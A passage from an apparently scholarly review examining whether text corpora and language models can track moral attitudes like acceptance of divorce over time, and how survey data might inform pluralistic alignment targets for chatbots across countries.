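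Linking can also supply the missing number in the formula. If a random sample of adults say what they think of divorce and whether they post about it, an analyst can estimate the combined factor and divide it out. But that survey has already measured the attitude, so the estimate would be useful only if the factor stayed stable long enough to correct the text in the years between surveys. The swing on X is a reason not to assume that it would. Jian and colleagues tried a related method, adding a group's real answers to three other survey questions to the prompt. This nearly halved the relative spread in GLM-4-9B's accuracy between countries. The method also requires a survey of the group, so it could estimate answers to questions that an existing survey didn't ask, but it couldn't be used where there is no survey.

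The remaining option is to treat text as evidence about public discourse and make no claim about the public. The 82% in the example is then no longer an error, because it is the share of approving posts that someone reading about divorce will see. State media also belong in a Belarusian corpus, since they are part of what people in the country can read. Measuring discourse may be more useful than measuring public opinion to a historian of public debate, or to a developer who wants to know what a model has learned.

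## Whether text estimates follow moral change over decades

The international surveys begin in 1981, but books and newspapers exist from every decade of the past two centuries. If estimates from text could track moral change, historians could see how attitudes to divorce shifted long before anyone polled the public about it. Estimates of change over decades are harder to check than an estimate for a single year, because almost any two series that rise over the same period will seem to agree.

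### Why two rising lines agree

Suppose that surveys in four successive decades find that 20%, 25%, 40% and 45% of a country's public accept divorce, while an index of approving language in its newspapers stands at 10, 20, 25 and 35. The two series correlate at 0.94, but their changes from one decade to the next correlate at −1. Acceptance rises by 5, 15 and 5 points while the index rises by 10, 5 and 10, so the index rises least between the second and third decades, when acceptance rises most.

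The correlation of 0.94 reflects only that both series rose. Another quantity that rose over the same period, such as the number of televisions in the country, would probably correlate with acceptance of divorce about as well.

Comparing changes is fairer than comparing levels, but survey error makes the test harder to pass. If each national mean has a standard error of 0.09 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.13 (0.09 × √2). A real rise of 0.3 points between two waves is only a little over twice that standard error. A text-derived estimate could therefore match survey changes poorly partly because the survey measures them imprecisely.

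### A century of moral words

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They took the words from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has one set for each of its five foundations and a sixth for general morality, including "good", "evil" and "wrong". The frequencies came from Google Books, a collection of scanned books, mostly from university libraries. They expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its highest yearly frequency, then averaged the words in each set, so a rare word like "righteous" counts as much as "good".

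Words for general morality and for purity became much less frequent from 1900 to about 1980 and then rebounded sharply. Loyalty words rose throughout the century. Care words rose steeply after 1980, and authority words peaked in the late 1960s. The fairness words had no common pattern. When the researchers split them randomly into two halves, the halves correlated at −0.82, so an average of all the fairness words means very little.

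Wheeler and colleagues present these series as changes in the cultural salience of morality, and word counts can't support a stronger claim. The peak for authority was especially marked for words such as "rebel" and "defy", which writers could have used to condemn or to praise.

The researchers tentatively link the rebound after 1980 to the revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. That may be right, but a single turning point can't distinguish this explanation from anything else that changed around 1980. Having 108 years of data helps much less than one would expect, because neighbouring years are so alike. The general morality index correlated at 0.90 with its own value four years earlier, partly because the researchers had averaged each year with the three on either side. If the correlation fades steadily with time, that implies about 0.974 between one year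 and the next. For two series that persist this strongly, a standard approximation to the number of independent observations is

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

where n is the number of years and ρ the correlation between successive years. With 108 years and ρ at 0.974, the result is about 3. Anyone who correlated this index with an equally smooth series, such as church attendance, would in effect be comparing three points.

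### When the library changes instead of the culture

The mix of books in a collection also changes over time. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), whom Wheeler and colleagues cite, concluded that the English part of Google Books contains more and more scientific literature over the 20th century. Suppose that moral words make up 500 of every million words in general books and 100 of every million in scientific ones. If science grows from 10% of the collection to 40%, the overall rate falls by 26%, from 460 to 340 per million, even though the rate within each kind of book stays the same.

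Wheeler and colleagues reply that some kinds of moral language rose over the century, which would be unexpected if neutral scientific reports were diluting the rest of the collection. But their loyalty word set, which rose most steadily, includes "group". Scientific papers use that word constantly, as in "control group", so more science in the collection could raise the loyalty index while lowering the purity index. Wheeler and colleagues also left out 2008 because its word frequencies broke sharply with the preceding years. A culture is unlikely to change that abruptly, so the break probably came from the collection.

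An analyst who knows each book's type can hold the mix constant, for example by calculating a separate series for fiction. This removes the distortion from the growth of scientific publishing but not from changes within fiction, such as who could get a novel published. Google Books also counts what publishers printed, not what people read. The influence of Britain and the United States on English-language publishing shifted during the century, so a trend in the combined series could come from a change in the balance between British and American authors.

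### Reconstructing moral associations back to the 1850s

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, developed a more elaborate method called HistMoral. It aims to recover what people in the past would have said in the word-association task that Ramezani and Xu used. Its first score, moral relevance, is again the share of replies to a word that appear in a moral dictionary. A second score, moral polarity, separates positive moral replies from negative ones. If T replies to a word include P positive and N negative moral words, then

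moral polarity = (P − N) / 2T + 1/2

Suppose that 100 replies to "smoking" include 4 positive moral words and 16 negative ones. The relevance is 0.20 and the polarity is 0.44, slightly negative on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Polarity comes closer to approval than salience does, but it still depends on salience because the formula divides by all the replies. A word with only two moral replies in 100, both negative, has a polarity of 0.49, which is almost neutral.

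Nobody collected word associations in 1850, so HistMoral has to estimate these scores from text. For each decade, it finds the words that most often occur directly beside each word. The strength of each link depends on how much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict:

link(i, j) = max(0, log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ])

The method then uses BERT to calculate each word's average coordinates across that decade's sentences. A graph neural network, a model that works on linked items, combines each word's coordinates with those of its neighbours and turns the result into a score. The researchers trained this network on American text from the 2000s, with the modern word-association scores as the correct answers. They then applied it to earlier decades, back to the 1850s.

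The estimates correlated with the modern scores at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity on words held out of the training data. These are good results, but they compare different words in one decade. A method that gave "divorce" its modern score in every decade since 1850 would do just as well on this test. The method also assumes that the relation between how people write about a word and what they associate with it has stayed the same for 150 years. BERT learned from modern text, so its estimates for sentences from the 1850s may reflect modern associations.

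Ramezani and colleagues also ran historical checks. Names of diseases had higher moral relevance than random words, by 2.24 standard deviations, but this is again a difference between words. The check on countries and peoples at war is more useful because it compares the same words at different times. Their names had higher moral relevance and more negative polarity in decades when they were at war than in peacetime, but the differences were only 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations. So HistMoral detects some change in the expected direction, but far less clearly than it separates diseases from other words.

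Another of their results suggests that the scores may follow the news as much as values. In *The New York Times* between 1987 and 2007, the moral polarity of products such as petrol, bread and beef tended to fall in years when their prices rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.14). The researchers found articles that linked energy prices to political rivalry, and others about contaminated meat in 2005. Readers' moral views of beef presumably did not worsen and then recover with the coverage.

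The closest comparison with opinion over time uses polls by the American company Gallup. Ramezani and colleagues report that increases in moral association correspond to growing public concern about the same issues. This supports HistMoral as a measure of salience but provides little evidence about approval. Concern about divorce could grow because more people condemn it or because more people think the law makes it too difficult. Newspapers can also affect both measures by writing about an issue in moral terms and making readers worry about it.

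### Forty countries over two decades

A study of many countries can show whether estimates follow each country's own changes or only a shared trend, because countries change at different times and some reverse direction. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested this with elicited estimates for 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times in waves 4 to 7, between about 1999 and 2023. They placed each survey on the cultural map.

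The researchers then had four models estimate how adults in each country would answer the map's ten questions. One prompt named only the country, and another also named the year of the fieldwork. Each model gave its estimate as a distribution of answers, and the researchers averaged ten attempts. They calculated positions the same way for models and survey respondents, weighting each component of an axis equally.

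The models estimated countries' current positions fairly well. When the prompt named only the country, the average distance between a model's estimate and the country's position in the latest survey ranged from 0.153 for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen. Placing every country at the centre of this map would give an average error of 0.40, so Gemini removed about three-fifths of that error and Qwen about two-fifths. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were among the five worst cases. People in those countries produce plenty of text online, so a shortage of text can't be the only reason for the models' errors.

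#### Is the models' picture out of date?

Daryani and colleagues examined which period the models' answers resembled when the prompt gave no year. For the 36 countries where attitudes had changed appreciably, they found the survey wave closest to each answer. On average, that wave was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude. They conclude that the models lag several years behind.

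These figures probably overstate the lag. The comparison ends at the latest survey wave, so an error in a model's answer can make the model look behind that wave but never ahead of it. Even a model with no lag would show a positive average lag if its answers were imprecise.

Choosing one of each country's survey waves at random would pick the latest in 30% of cases and be 1.2 waves behind on average. Claude's answers were not much better than chance. They were closest to the latest wave in 36% of countries and were 0.97 waves behind on average. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance, with answers closest to the latest wave in 56% and 58% of countries.

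On average, Gemini's answers were closest to the latest survey wave, at 0.155 units, compared with 0.186 for the wave before and 0.226 for the one before that. The other models showed the same pattern. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models match wave 7 best. The models seem to reflect fairly recent attitudes in each country, but the size of any lag is uncertain.

#### How much of the change the models recovered

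When the prompt included the year, the models' estimates for most countries moved in roughly the right direction. The overall movement was within 90° of the country's own in 83% to 92% of cases. But nearly every country in the sample moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values, so a model could get this result by applying the same modernising trend to every country.

The models tended to underestimate change in countries where attitudes moved clearly and overestimate it where they barely moved. In the ten countries that moved clearly in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the share of the surveyed movement that a model typically recovered ranged from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. In Russia, Colombia, Cyprus and the Philippines, which barely changed, every model produced more movement than the survey did, typically 0.113 to 0.170 units compared with 0.097 in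 the survey. A model that applies a similar moderate trend everywhere would be expected to make both errors.

The researchers chose these groups by how far each country moved in the surveys, so a change in fieldwork that exaggerated a country's movement would also have made it more likely to join the first group. That may account for some of the shortfall, but probably not for a third to a half of the change. Gemini spread the countries about as widely across the map as the survey did but recovered only 56% of the change over time, so the shortfall isn't simply due to models avoiding extreme positions.

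#### The test of timing

Daryani and colleagues then tested whether the models captured when each country changed. They split each path into steps from one wave to the next and calculated the cosine of the angle between the model's step and the real one. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Then they shuffled the model's steps, which preserves a general trend but removes any information about timing. For example, the model's step for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the country's real step for 2012 to 2017.

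| Model | Share of change recovered, 10 countries | Average cosine, correct order | Average cosine, shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68% | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 |

Most of the agreement remains after the shuffling, about 70% of it for Gemini and practically all of it for Qwen. Qwen recovered the largest share of the change, but its estimates showed no sign of tracking when it happened, much like the text index that correlated at 0.94 with opinion. The difference shuffling makes is statistically distinguishable from zero only for Gemini and, barely, for Claude.

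The test is weak for the 26 countries with three waves because their two steps can only be swapped. In the 14 countries with four waves, the differences were larger, at 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT-5.5, while Qwen's was still close to zero. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the shuffles include the correct order, which is half of the possible orders for two steps but only a sixth for three. When the researchers instead dropped nine countries with incomplete questionnaires, only Gemini's result held up. Gemini's estimates seem to contain some information about timing, but the evidence for the other models is weak.

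#### Countries that turned back

A shared trend does not help when a country reverses direction. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries that did, turning by 129° to 169°: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's estimates turned by at least 120° at the same wave and covered at least half the real distance in the two steps around the turn.

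Four of the 24 combinations of country and model passed: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Three more turned sharply enough but moved too little. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen's estimates did not turn sharply at any of the six points.

Even the seven sharp turns are not evidence of knowledge, because we would expect eight in 24 cases by chance. Two steps in random directions form an angle of 120° or more a third of the time.

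Some of the reversals might be survey errors caused by, for example, a change in how a national team drew its sample. The researchers checked each reversal against Welzel's secular and emancipative values scales and dropped Vietnam, where those scales showed an almost straight path. The scales come from the same interviews, so this check can rule out an artifact of the map but not a problem with the fieldwork.

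The models had very probably seen many of these survey results in training, which should have made the test easier than estimating change in a country or period without surveys. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may hold historical information that mentioning the year doesn't bring out, and better prompts might improve the results. For now, a model's accuracy about a country's current moral attitudes is not a good reason to trust its estimates of how those attitudes changed.

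### Filling gaps in a survey's own record

Models predict past opinion much better when they can learn directly from survey answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) uses the General Social Survey, which has questioned national samples of Americans since 1972. Interview time is limited, so the survey asks many questions only in some years. It often starts asking about an issue, such as same-sex marriage, after opinion has begun to shift. Kim and Lee use the term "retrodiction" for filling in the missing years.

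The data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, with answers reduced to two options, such as agree and disagree. A language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the wording of each question into coordinates. The system also learns coordinates for each respondent and each survey year from the answers. Another network combines all three to predict the probability that a given person would agree with a given question in a given year. To estimate public opinion, the researchers average the individual predictions using survey weights and correct for a bias that the averaging introduces.

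In the retrodiction test, the system predicted the answers to a question in a given year after all of them had been removed. Its score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers that some respondents skipped | 0.868 |
| All answers to a question in a missing year | 0.862 |
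| Missing years before the question's first appearance | 0.842 |
| Questions that the survey never asked | 0.701 |

In retrodiction, the system has data on how people in other years answered the same question and how people in the missing year answered other questions. If people who opposed premarital sex in 2010 usually opposed same-sex marriage too, then people's answers about premarital sex in 1990 are a good clue to what they would have said about same-sex marriage. When a question has never been asked, the system can use only its wording to relate it to other questions. When the researchers scrambled the question coordinates, the score fell to 0.51, no better than chance.

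These scores don't directly measure whether the system follows change. Like a pooled correlation, they rise when the system captures that some opinions are more popular than others and that some people are more liberal. Scrambling the coordinates for the survey year lowered the retrodiction score only from 0.857 to 0.849. The system may still use information about time, since the survey draws new people in each round and their own coordinates can reflect the period. But a high score for individuals is weak evidence that the system follows trends.

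A better check is to compare the predicted national averages with other organisations' polls from years when the General Social Survey did not ask the question. Kim and Lee searched an archive of 17,828 American surveys for matching questions and report that their system also performed strongly on these.

Retrodiction could be very useful for questions that the WVS added late or that a national team left out of one wave. But it can only extend an existing survey, because the system needs respondents from the year in question. It could estimate what Americans thought of same-sex marriage in 1975, when interviewers asked a national sample about other things, but not in 1925, for which there are no respondents.

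### Models trained only on old text

To cover the years before surveys, researchers have begun to train language models only on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

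A current model told to answer as if it were 1929 may still draw on information about later events in its training data. Talkie avoids this problem, provided that no later text slipped into its own training data. Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that historical models might serve as simulated participants in psychological studies, approximating the responses of people researchers can no longer question.

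A cutoff date keeps later opinions out, but it doesn't make the writers representative. Some of Talkie's sources are especially narrow, such as patents written by inventors and court decisions written by judges. Published divorce decisions usually come from contested cases, so a model could learn a lot from them about adultery and cruelty but very little about how neighbours regarded a divorced woman. Yakura and colleagues accept that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

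No one can check Talkie's estimates against surveys from the same period. The archive that Kim and Lee searched contains American polls going back only to 1935, five years after Talkie's cutoff, and most countries had no national survey of moral attitudes until decades later. Diaries, votes, laws and divorce rates offer some evidence about earlier attitudes, but each has its own selection problems. Divorce rates, for example, depend on the law and on whether women could support themselves.

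Researchers could test the approach on years that have surveys by training one model on text up to 1975, another on text up to 1985 and so on, then comparing each model's answers with American surveys from its cutoff year. If the differences between the models matched the timing of real changes in opinion, including any reversals, that would be some reason to trust a model with a cutoff of 1930. Applying the results to 1930 would still be an extrapolation, because the mix of people who published then was different from the mix in 1975.

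### Why complaints of moral decline are poor evidence

Yakura and colleagues tested whether chatting with Talkie would change what people today believe about the past. They did not use it to measure past attitudes. In their experiment, 240 participants chatted with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predicted whether it would label morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, those who chatted with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral.

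This result doesn't depend on Talkie being accurate about 1930, because a model with a badly distorted picture of the period could change people's minds just as well. Besides having a different cutoff date, Talkie is also far smaller than the other model and less coherent in long conversations.

The belief in moral decline, which the experiment weakened, is common. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people consistently regard their contemporaries as less kind, honest and good than people in the past. Yet in surveys over the years, people's ratings of the morality of their contemporaries stayed fairly stable. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore call the decline an illusion. Stable ratings aren't conclusive, because people may judge each generation by a different standard, but they don't support the idea of a steady decline.

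The same caution applies to surveys that ask about morality in general. Gallup (2026) asked Americans to rate the overall state of moral values in their country, which measures what they think of other people's morals, not what they approve of themselves. People could give gloomy answers every year for decades while their conduct and their own moral attitudes stayed the same.

Books and newspapers also record the belief that morals are declining. If most writers in every generation believe that morals were better when they were young, a corpus will contain complaints of decline from every decade, whether or not morals did decline. A language model trained on that text may learn that the past was more moral simply because so many people wrote that it was.

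Complaints about moral decline could even make attitudes to a particular practice appear to move in the wrong direction. A writer who makes such a complaint may mean that people have become too relaxed about divorce. These complaints would become more common as acceptance of divorce spread, so an index based on their tone would show the public turning against divorce while surveys showed growing acceptance.

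## Choosing alignment targets when values differ between populations

A developer who knew exactly what people in every country think about divorce would still have to decide how a chatbot should answer questions about it. The chatbot could set out the main views, argue from whichever view the user picks, or give each answer as often as the public does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines these as three forms of pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems for people whose values differ. Each form needs a different kind of accuracy, so an estimate that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

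### Three uses for an estimate of opinion

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures of success:

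coverage = supported views that the model presents / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model presents / all views that the model presents

If a public holds four views on divorce, and a model presents three of them along with two that nobody holds, its coverage is 0.75 and its validity is 0.6.

Text is unusually useful here because exact shares matter little. In the earlier example, 40% of a public approved of divorce, while 82% of posts expressed approval. The posts badly overestimate approval, but they contain both views and the reasons for them, which a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't give. Text fails when the people who hold a view write nothing, whereas a survey can at least reveal that they exist.

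Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. If the standard is too loose, the model may give a fringe opinion the same standing as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but then the developer needs to know the approximate level of support after all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this form may fit current training methods fairly well, because long answers usually mention several perspectives.

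A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective, such as that of a country, a religion or a school of philosophy. To answer for different countries, it must reproduce the differences between them accurately, so within-item correlations are the most relevant evidence. By that standard, GPT-4 might be good enough on homosexuality but not on fare dodging. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups agree, because a model could wrongly give different answers for, say, Danes and Swedes.

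Some perspectives require evidence other than surveys. If a user asks for the Catholic view of divorce, the Church's teaching is a better source than a survey of Catholics, many of whom may disagree with that teaching.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

In the German survey, 41% of those who answered rated divorce 10 (always justifiable) and 20% gave it the middle rating of 5. A model that matched Germany would call divorce always justifiable in about two conversations out of five and give the middle rating in one out of five. That makes sense for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to advise people. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as the public holds them, a drawback that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge.

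This form needs exact shares, which in practice must come from a survey or an estimate checked closely against one. Even an estimate that matches the national figure perfectly can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favour of an option. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the national figure of 50% exactly right. In another of their examples, 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. It misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it predicts that nobody holds a view that one person in ten holds.

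The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make its answers match a population's survey answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the two before and after this training, with 0 being a perfect match. For Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.42 to 0.43 for GPT-3. These models are old, and the researchers were not sure that the two GPT-3 versions were a true before-and-after pair.

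Researchers have paid the least attention to Overton pluralism, the form that text suits best. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that state both a form of pluralism and the people it refers to. Some papers cover several combinations, so there are 38 cases in total: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. None of the Overton cases compared countries. Wu and Bodhwani don't claim that their review is exhaustive, but it suggests that nobody has properly tested whether a model can present the range of views that people in a particular country hold.

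### A default for questions about divorce

Suppose a developer needs a default for questions about divorce in a country whose people have published little online, but which has a recent national survey. In that survey, 40% of respondents chose 2 on the 10-point scale, 20% chose 5 and 40% chose 8.

The mean is 5, so a model built around it would express a lukewarm view of divorce to everyone, though only a fifth of the public holds that view. The mean is useful for comparing this country with others, but as a target it replaces the views of two large groups with a compromise that neither chose.

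The distribution includes both people who accept divorce and people who oppose it. The developer could use it to check that the model presents the cases for and against divorce, and to answer a user who asks what people in the country think. It would be a poor guide to which verdict to give a particular user, because picking one at random in proportion to the survey could give two neighbours with the same problem opposite advice.

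If a survey exists, a text-derived estimate adds little as a target. In the Utrecht group's tests, even the best models missed national means on divorce by the equivalent of about 1 point on average. That error could turn a mean of 5 into 4 or 6, which could change a default from neutral to mildly disapproving or mildly approving. The error is probably larger where people write little online, and the estimate may be several years out of date. Without a survey, the developer can't tell how large the error is. Running a small survey may then be more useful than improving the prompt. A simple random sample of 400 people would estimate the share who accept divorce to within about 5 percentage points.

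The developer could also set no national target and have the model explain the considerations without giving a verdict. The developer would need to design this behavior explicitly, because a model without a target still has tendencies. GPT-4o mini's own ratings of divorce stayed near those of rich Western countries whichever language the researchers used. Without that design, users will probably get something close to Western opinion.

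The choice of target also depends on what the user is asking. "What do people here think of divorce?" is a factual question, and the survey distribution, with its date, is the best answer. "How do I file for divorce?" requires an explanation of the law. If a woman says that her husband beats her and asks whether she may leave him, her safety matters far more than the national average. Only a question like "Is divorce wrong?" raises the problem of choosing a default moral view. For that question, the strongest option is to present the main views without giving a national verdict. The survey can be used to check that no main view is missing, and text can supply arguments for each.

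### Training a model on survey answers

Some researchers have trained models directly on WVS answers. *CultureLLM* (2024), an early example, started from 50 WVS questions paired with the answers of different cultures. Researchers later found that such training can bring a model closer to survey answers while making it worse at telling countries apart.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, studied six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model answer 31 WVS questions as particular people from 14 countries, such as a Chinese woman of a given age, education and social class. They then trained the models on answers from 20 respondents per country and tested them on other respondents.

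The alignment measure compares a simulated person's answer with the real person's answer and gives partial credit for close answers on ordered scales. After training, alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity, which measures how much answers differ between simulated people from different countries, fell sharply.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question, before | Options used per question, after |
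|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

After training, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 gave nearly every simulated person the same answer to a given question, whatever the country.

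Scoring a model by how many individuals' answers it matches rewards it for always giving the majority answer. Suppose that 60% of people say yes to a question, 40% say no, and nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of person the model is playing. A model that always says yes matches 60% of individuals. A model that says yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the public's split but matches only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of individuals.

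For the same reason, a model's best guesses for each person should be less diverse than real people's answers, which also differ for reasons that age and education don't reveal. So 37.9 is too high a standard for single guesses. But even by a lower standard, a model that uses barely more than one option across 14 countries varies too little, because the most common answer surely differs between some of them.

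The models didn't always choose the majority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. "Somewhat" would have been the safest guess, because an answer given by more than half of the people has the best average score on this measure. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the models' answer as a safe middle option.

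Training can reduce alignment for particular groups. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell in every model family, most steeply in the Qwen models, from 51.5 to 37.6. The study tested only one training method and only small models, so reinforcement learning or larger models might give different results.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, looked for the same problem in a practical task. They trained a separate version of each model on WVS data for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region, and then had every version identify offensive posts from all ten. If the training worked, the Korean version should do best on Korean posts, the Greek version on Greek posts and so on. They summarised this as

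D = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is how well the version for culture j did on posts from culture i. The score is 1 if every version is the best at its own culture's posts.

With WVS data alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76, so each version was on average 24% worse on its own culture's posts than the best version was. Adding short scenarios about everyday norms from NormAd raised Llama's score to 0.89, but raised Gemma's only from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen's from 0.92 to 0.94. When Wikipedia articles were also added, two of the models scored worse than with the survey alone and the third scored the same.

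A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because if the ten versions were identical, they would all tie for best on every set of posts and the score would also be 1. Qwen's 0.92 could mean that its versions had learned distinct cultures or that training had barely changed them. Llama's 0.76 is better evidence, but it is limited because knowing how Koreans rate divorce may not help a model recognise a Korean insult. The survey training also slightly lowered Llama's average score on a test of general knowledge, from 45.4 to 42.8.

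These results are a reason to avoid training on individual survey answers with a score that rewards the most likely one. They don't show that training on survey data inevitably makes a model's answers less varied. Training on whole distributions would at least reward a model for matching the spread of answers, and separate checks could test whether it preserves differences between countries and minority answers.

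### Whether measured attitudes should be targets at all

One reason to use measured attitudes is that a model always has some default. If it doesn't come from a public, it comes from the developer's staff, the people who rate answers during training and the accidents of the training text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls the result a "Silicon Valley default". People affected by a system arguably deserve a say in how it behaves, and a national sample gives people who never write anything the same weight as those who write every day.

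Evidence from Meta suggests a large mismatch between people's preferences and language models' replies. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, and the replies leaned towards different ends of the cultural map's axes. One reply to someone who had suffered a loss might offer comfort through faith, and another a secular thought about healing. In every country, people's choices spread across all four quarters of the map. The English replies of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quarter, and their range matched only 41% of people's preferences.

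The researchers left out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. Those participants may have been happy with what current models write, so the true mismatch could be smaller than reported. Preferences also vary widely within each country, which counts against using a single national default. For example, the American average serves an American who wants a religious reply no better than the French average does.

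The opposing side holds that what most people believe doesn't settle what is right. Over about twelve years, for example, Kenyans became much less likely to call divorce unacceptable. A model that followed the surveys would have changed its moral advice at the same pace, even if nobody had learned anything new about divorce. Many people would object to that, although someone who thinks morality is whatever a society accepts need not.

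The objection is most serious where a majority opposes the rights of a minority. If 90% of a country's people say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a model that represents them faithfully will give that answer to a gay teenager who asks for help. The respondents also never agreed to this use of their answers. Interviewers asked for their opinion of certain conduct and did not ask what a model should tell other people.

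#### Human rights as a limit

Critics of majority opinion as an alignment target need another standard, and human rights law is an obvious candidate because governments have publicly endorsed it. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models that resemble more of the world are more likely to conflict with that standard. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers put WVS questions to five models and measured how strongly each model's similarity to a country depended on whether the country was Western. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The table gives the percentage of answers judged to be violations.

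| Model | Western lean (rank correlation) | Universal Declaration | Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, leaned least towards the West and had the most violations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For instance, it agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, which matches the gaps of 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points between GPT-4 and the two least Western models.

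The numbers support that conclusion only weakly. GPT-3.5 leaned furthest towards the West, but its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's. BLOOM had fewer violations under all three regional charters than Llama 3, which leaned more to the West. (The 16.7 printed for GPT-3.5 under the Asian charter may be an error, because the paper marks Llama 3 as the worst model there.) GPT-4 did best throughout, but it was also probably the most capable of the five models, which could explain its result just as well as Western values could.

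The judging is another weakness. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges agreed with human assessors 91% of the time, so their error rate was larger than any of the gaps under the Universal Declaration. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were both judges and models under test. Some "violations" were factual claims rather than moral views. For example, when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

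The conflict is real whatever the size of the effect in these five models. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that a man beating his wife is never justified. A model can't match Tajik opinion on that question and also treat violence against women as always wrong.

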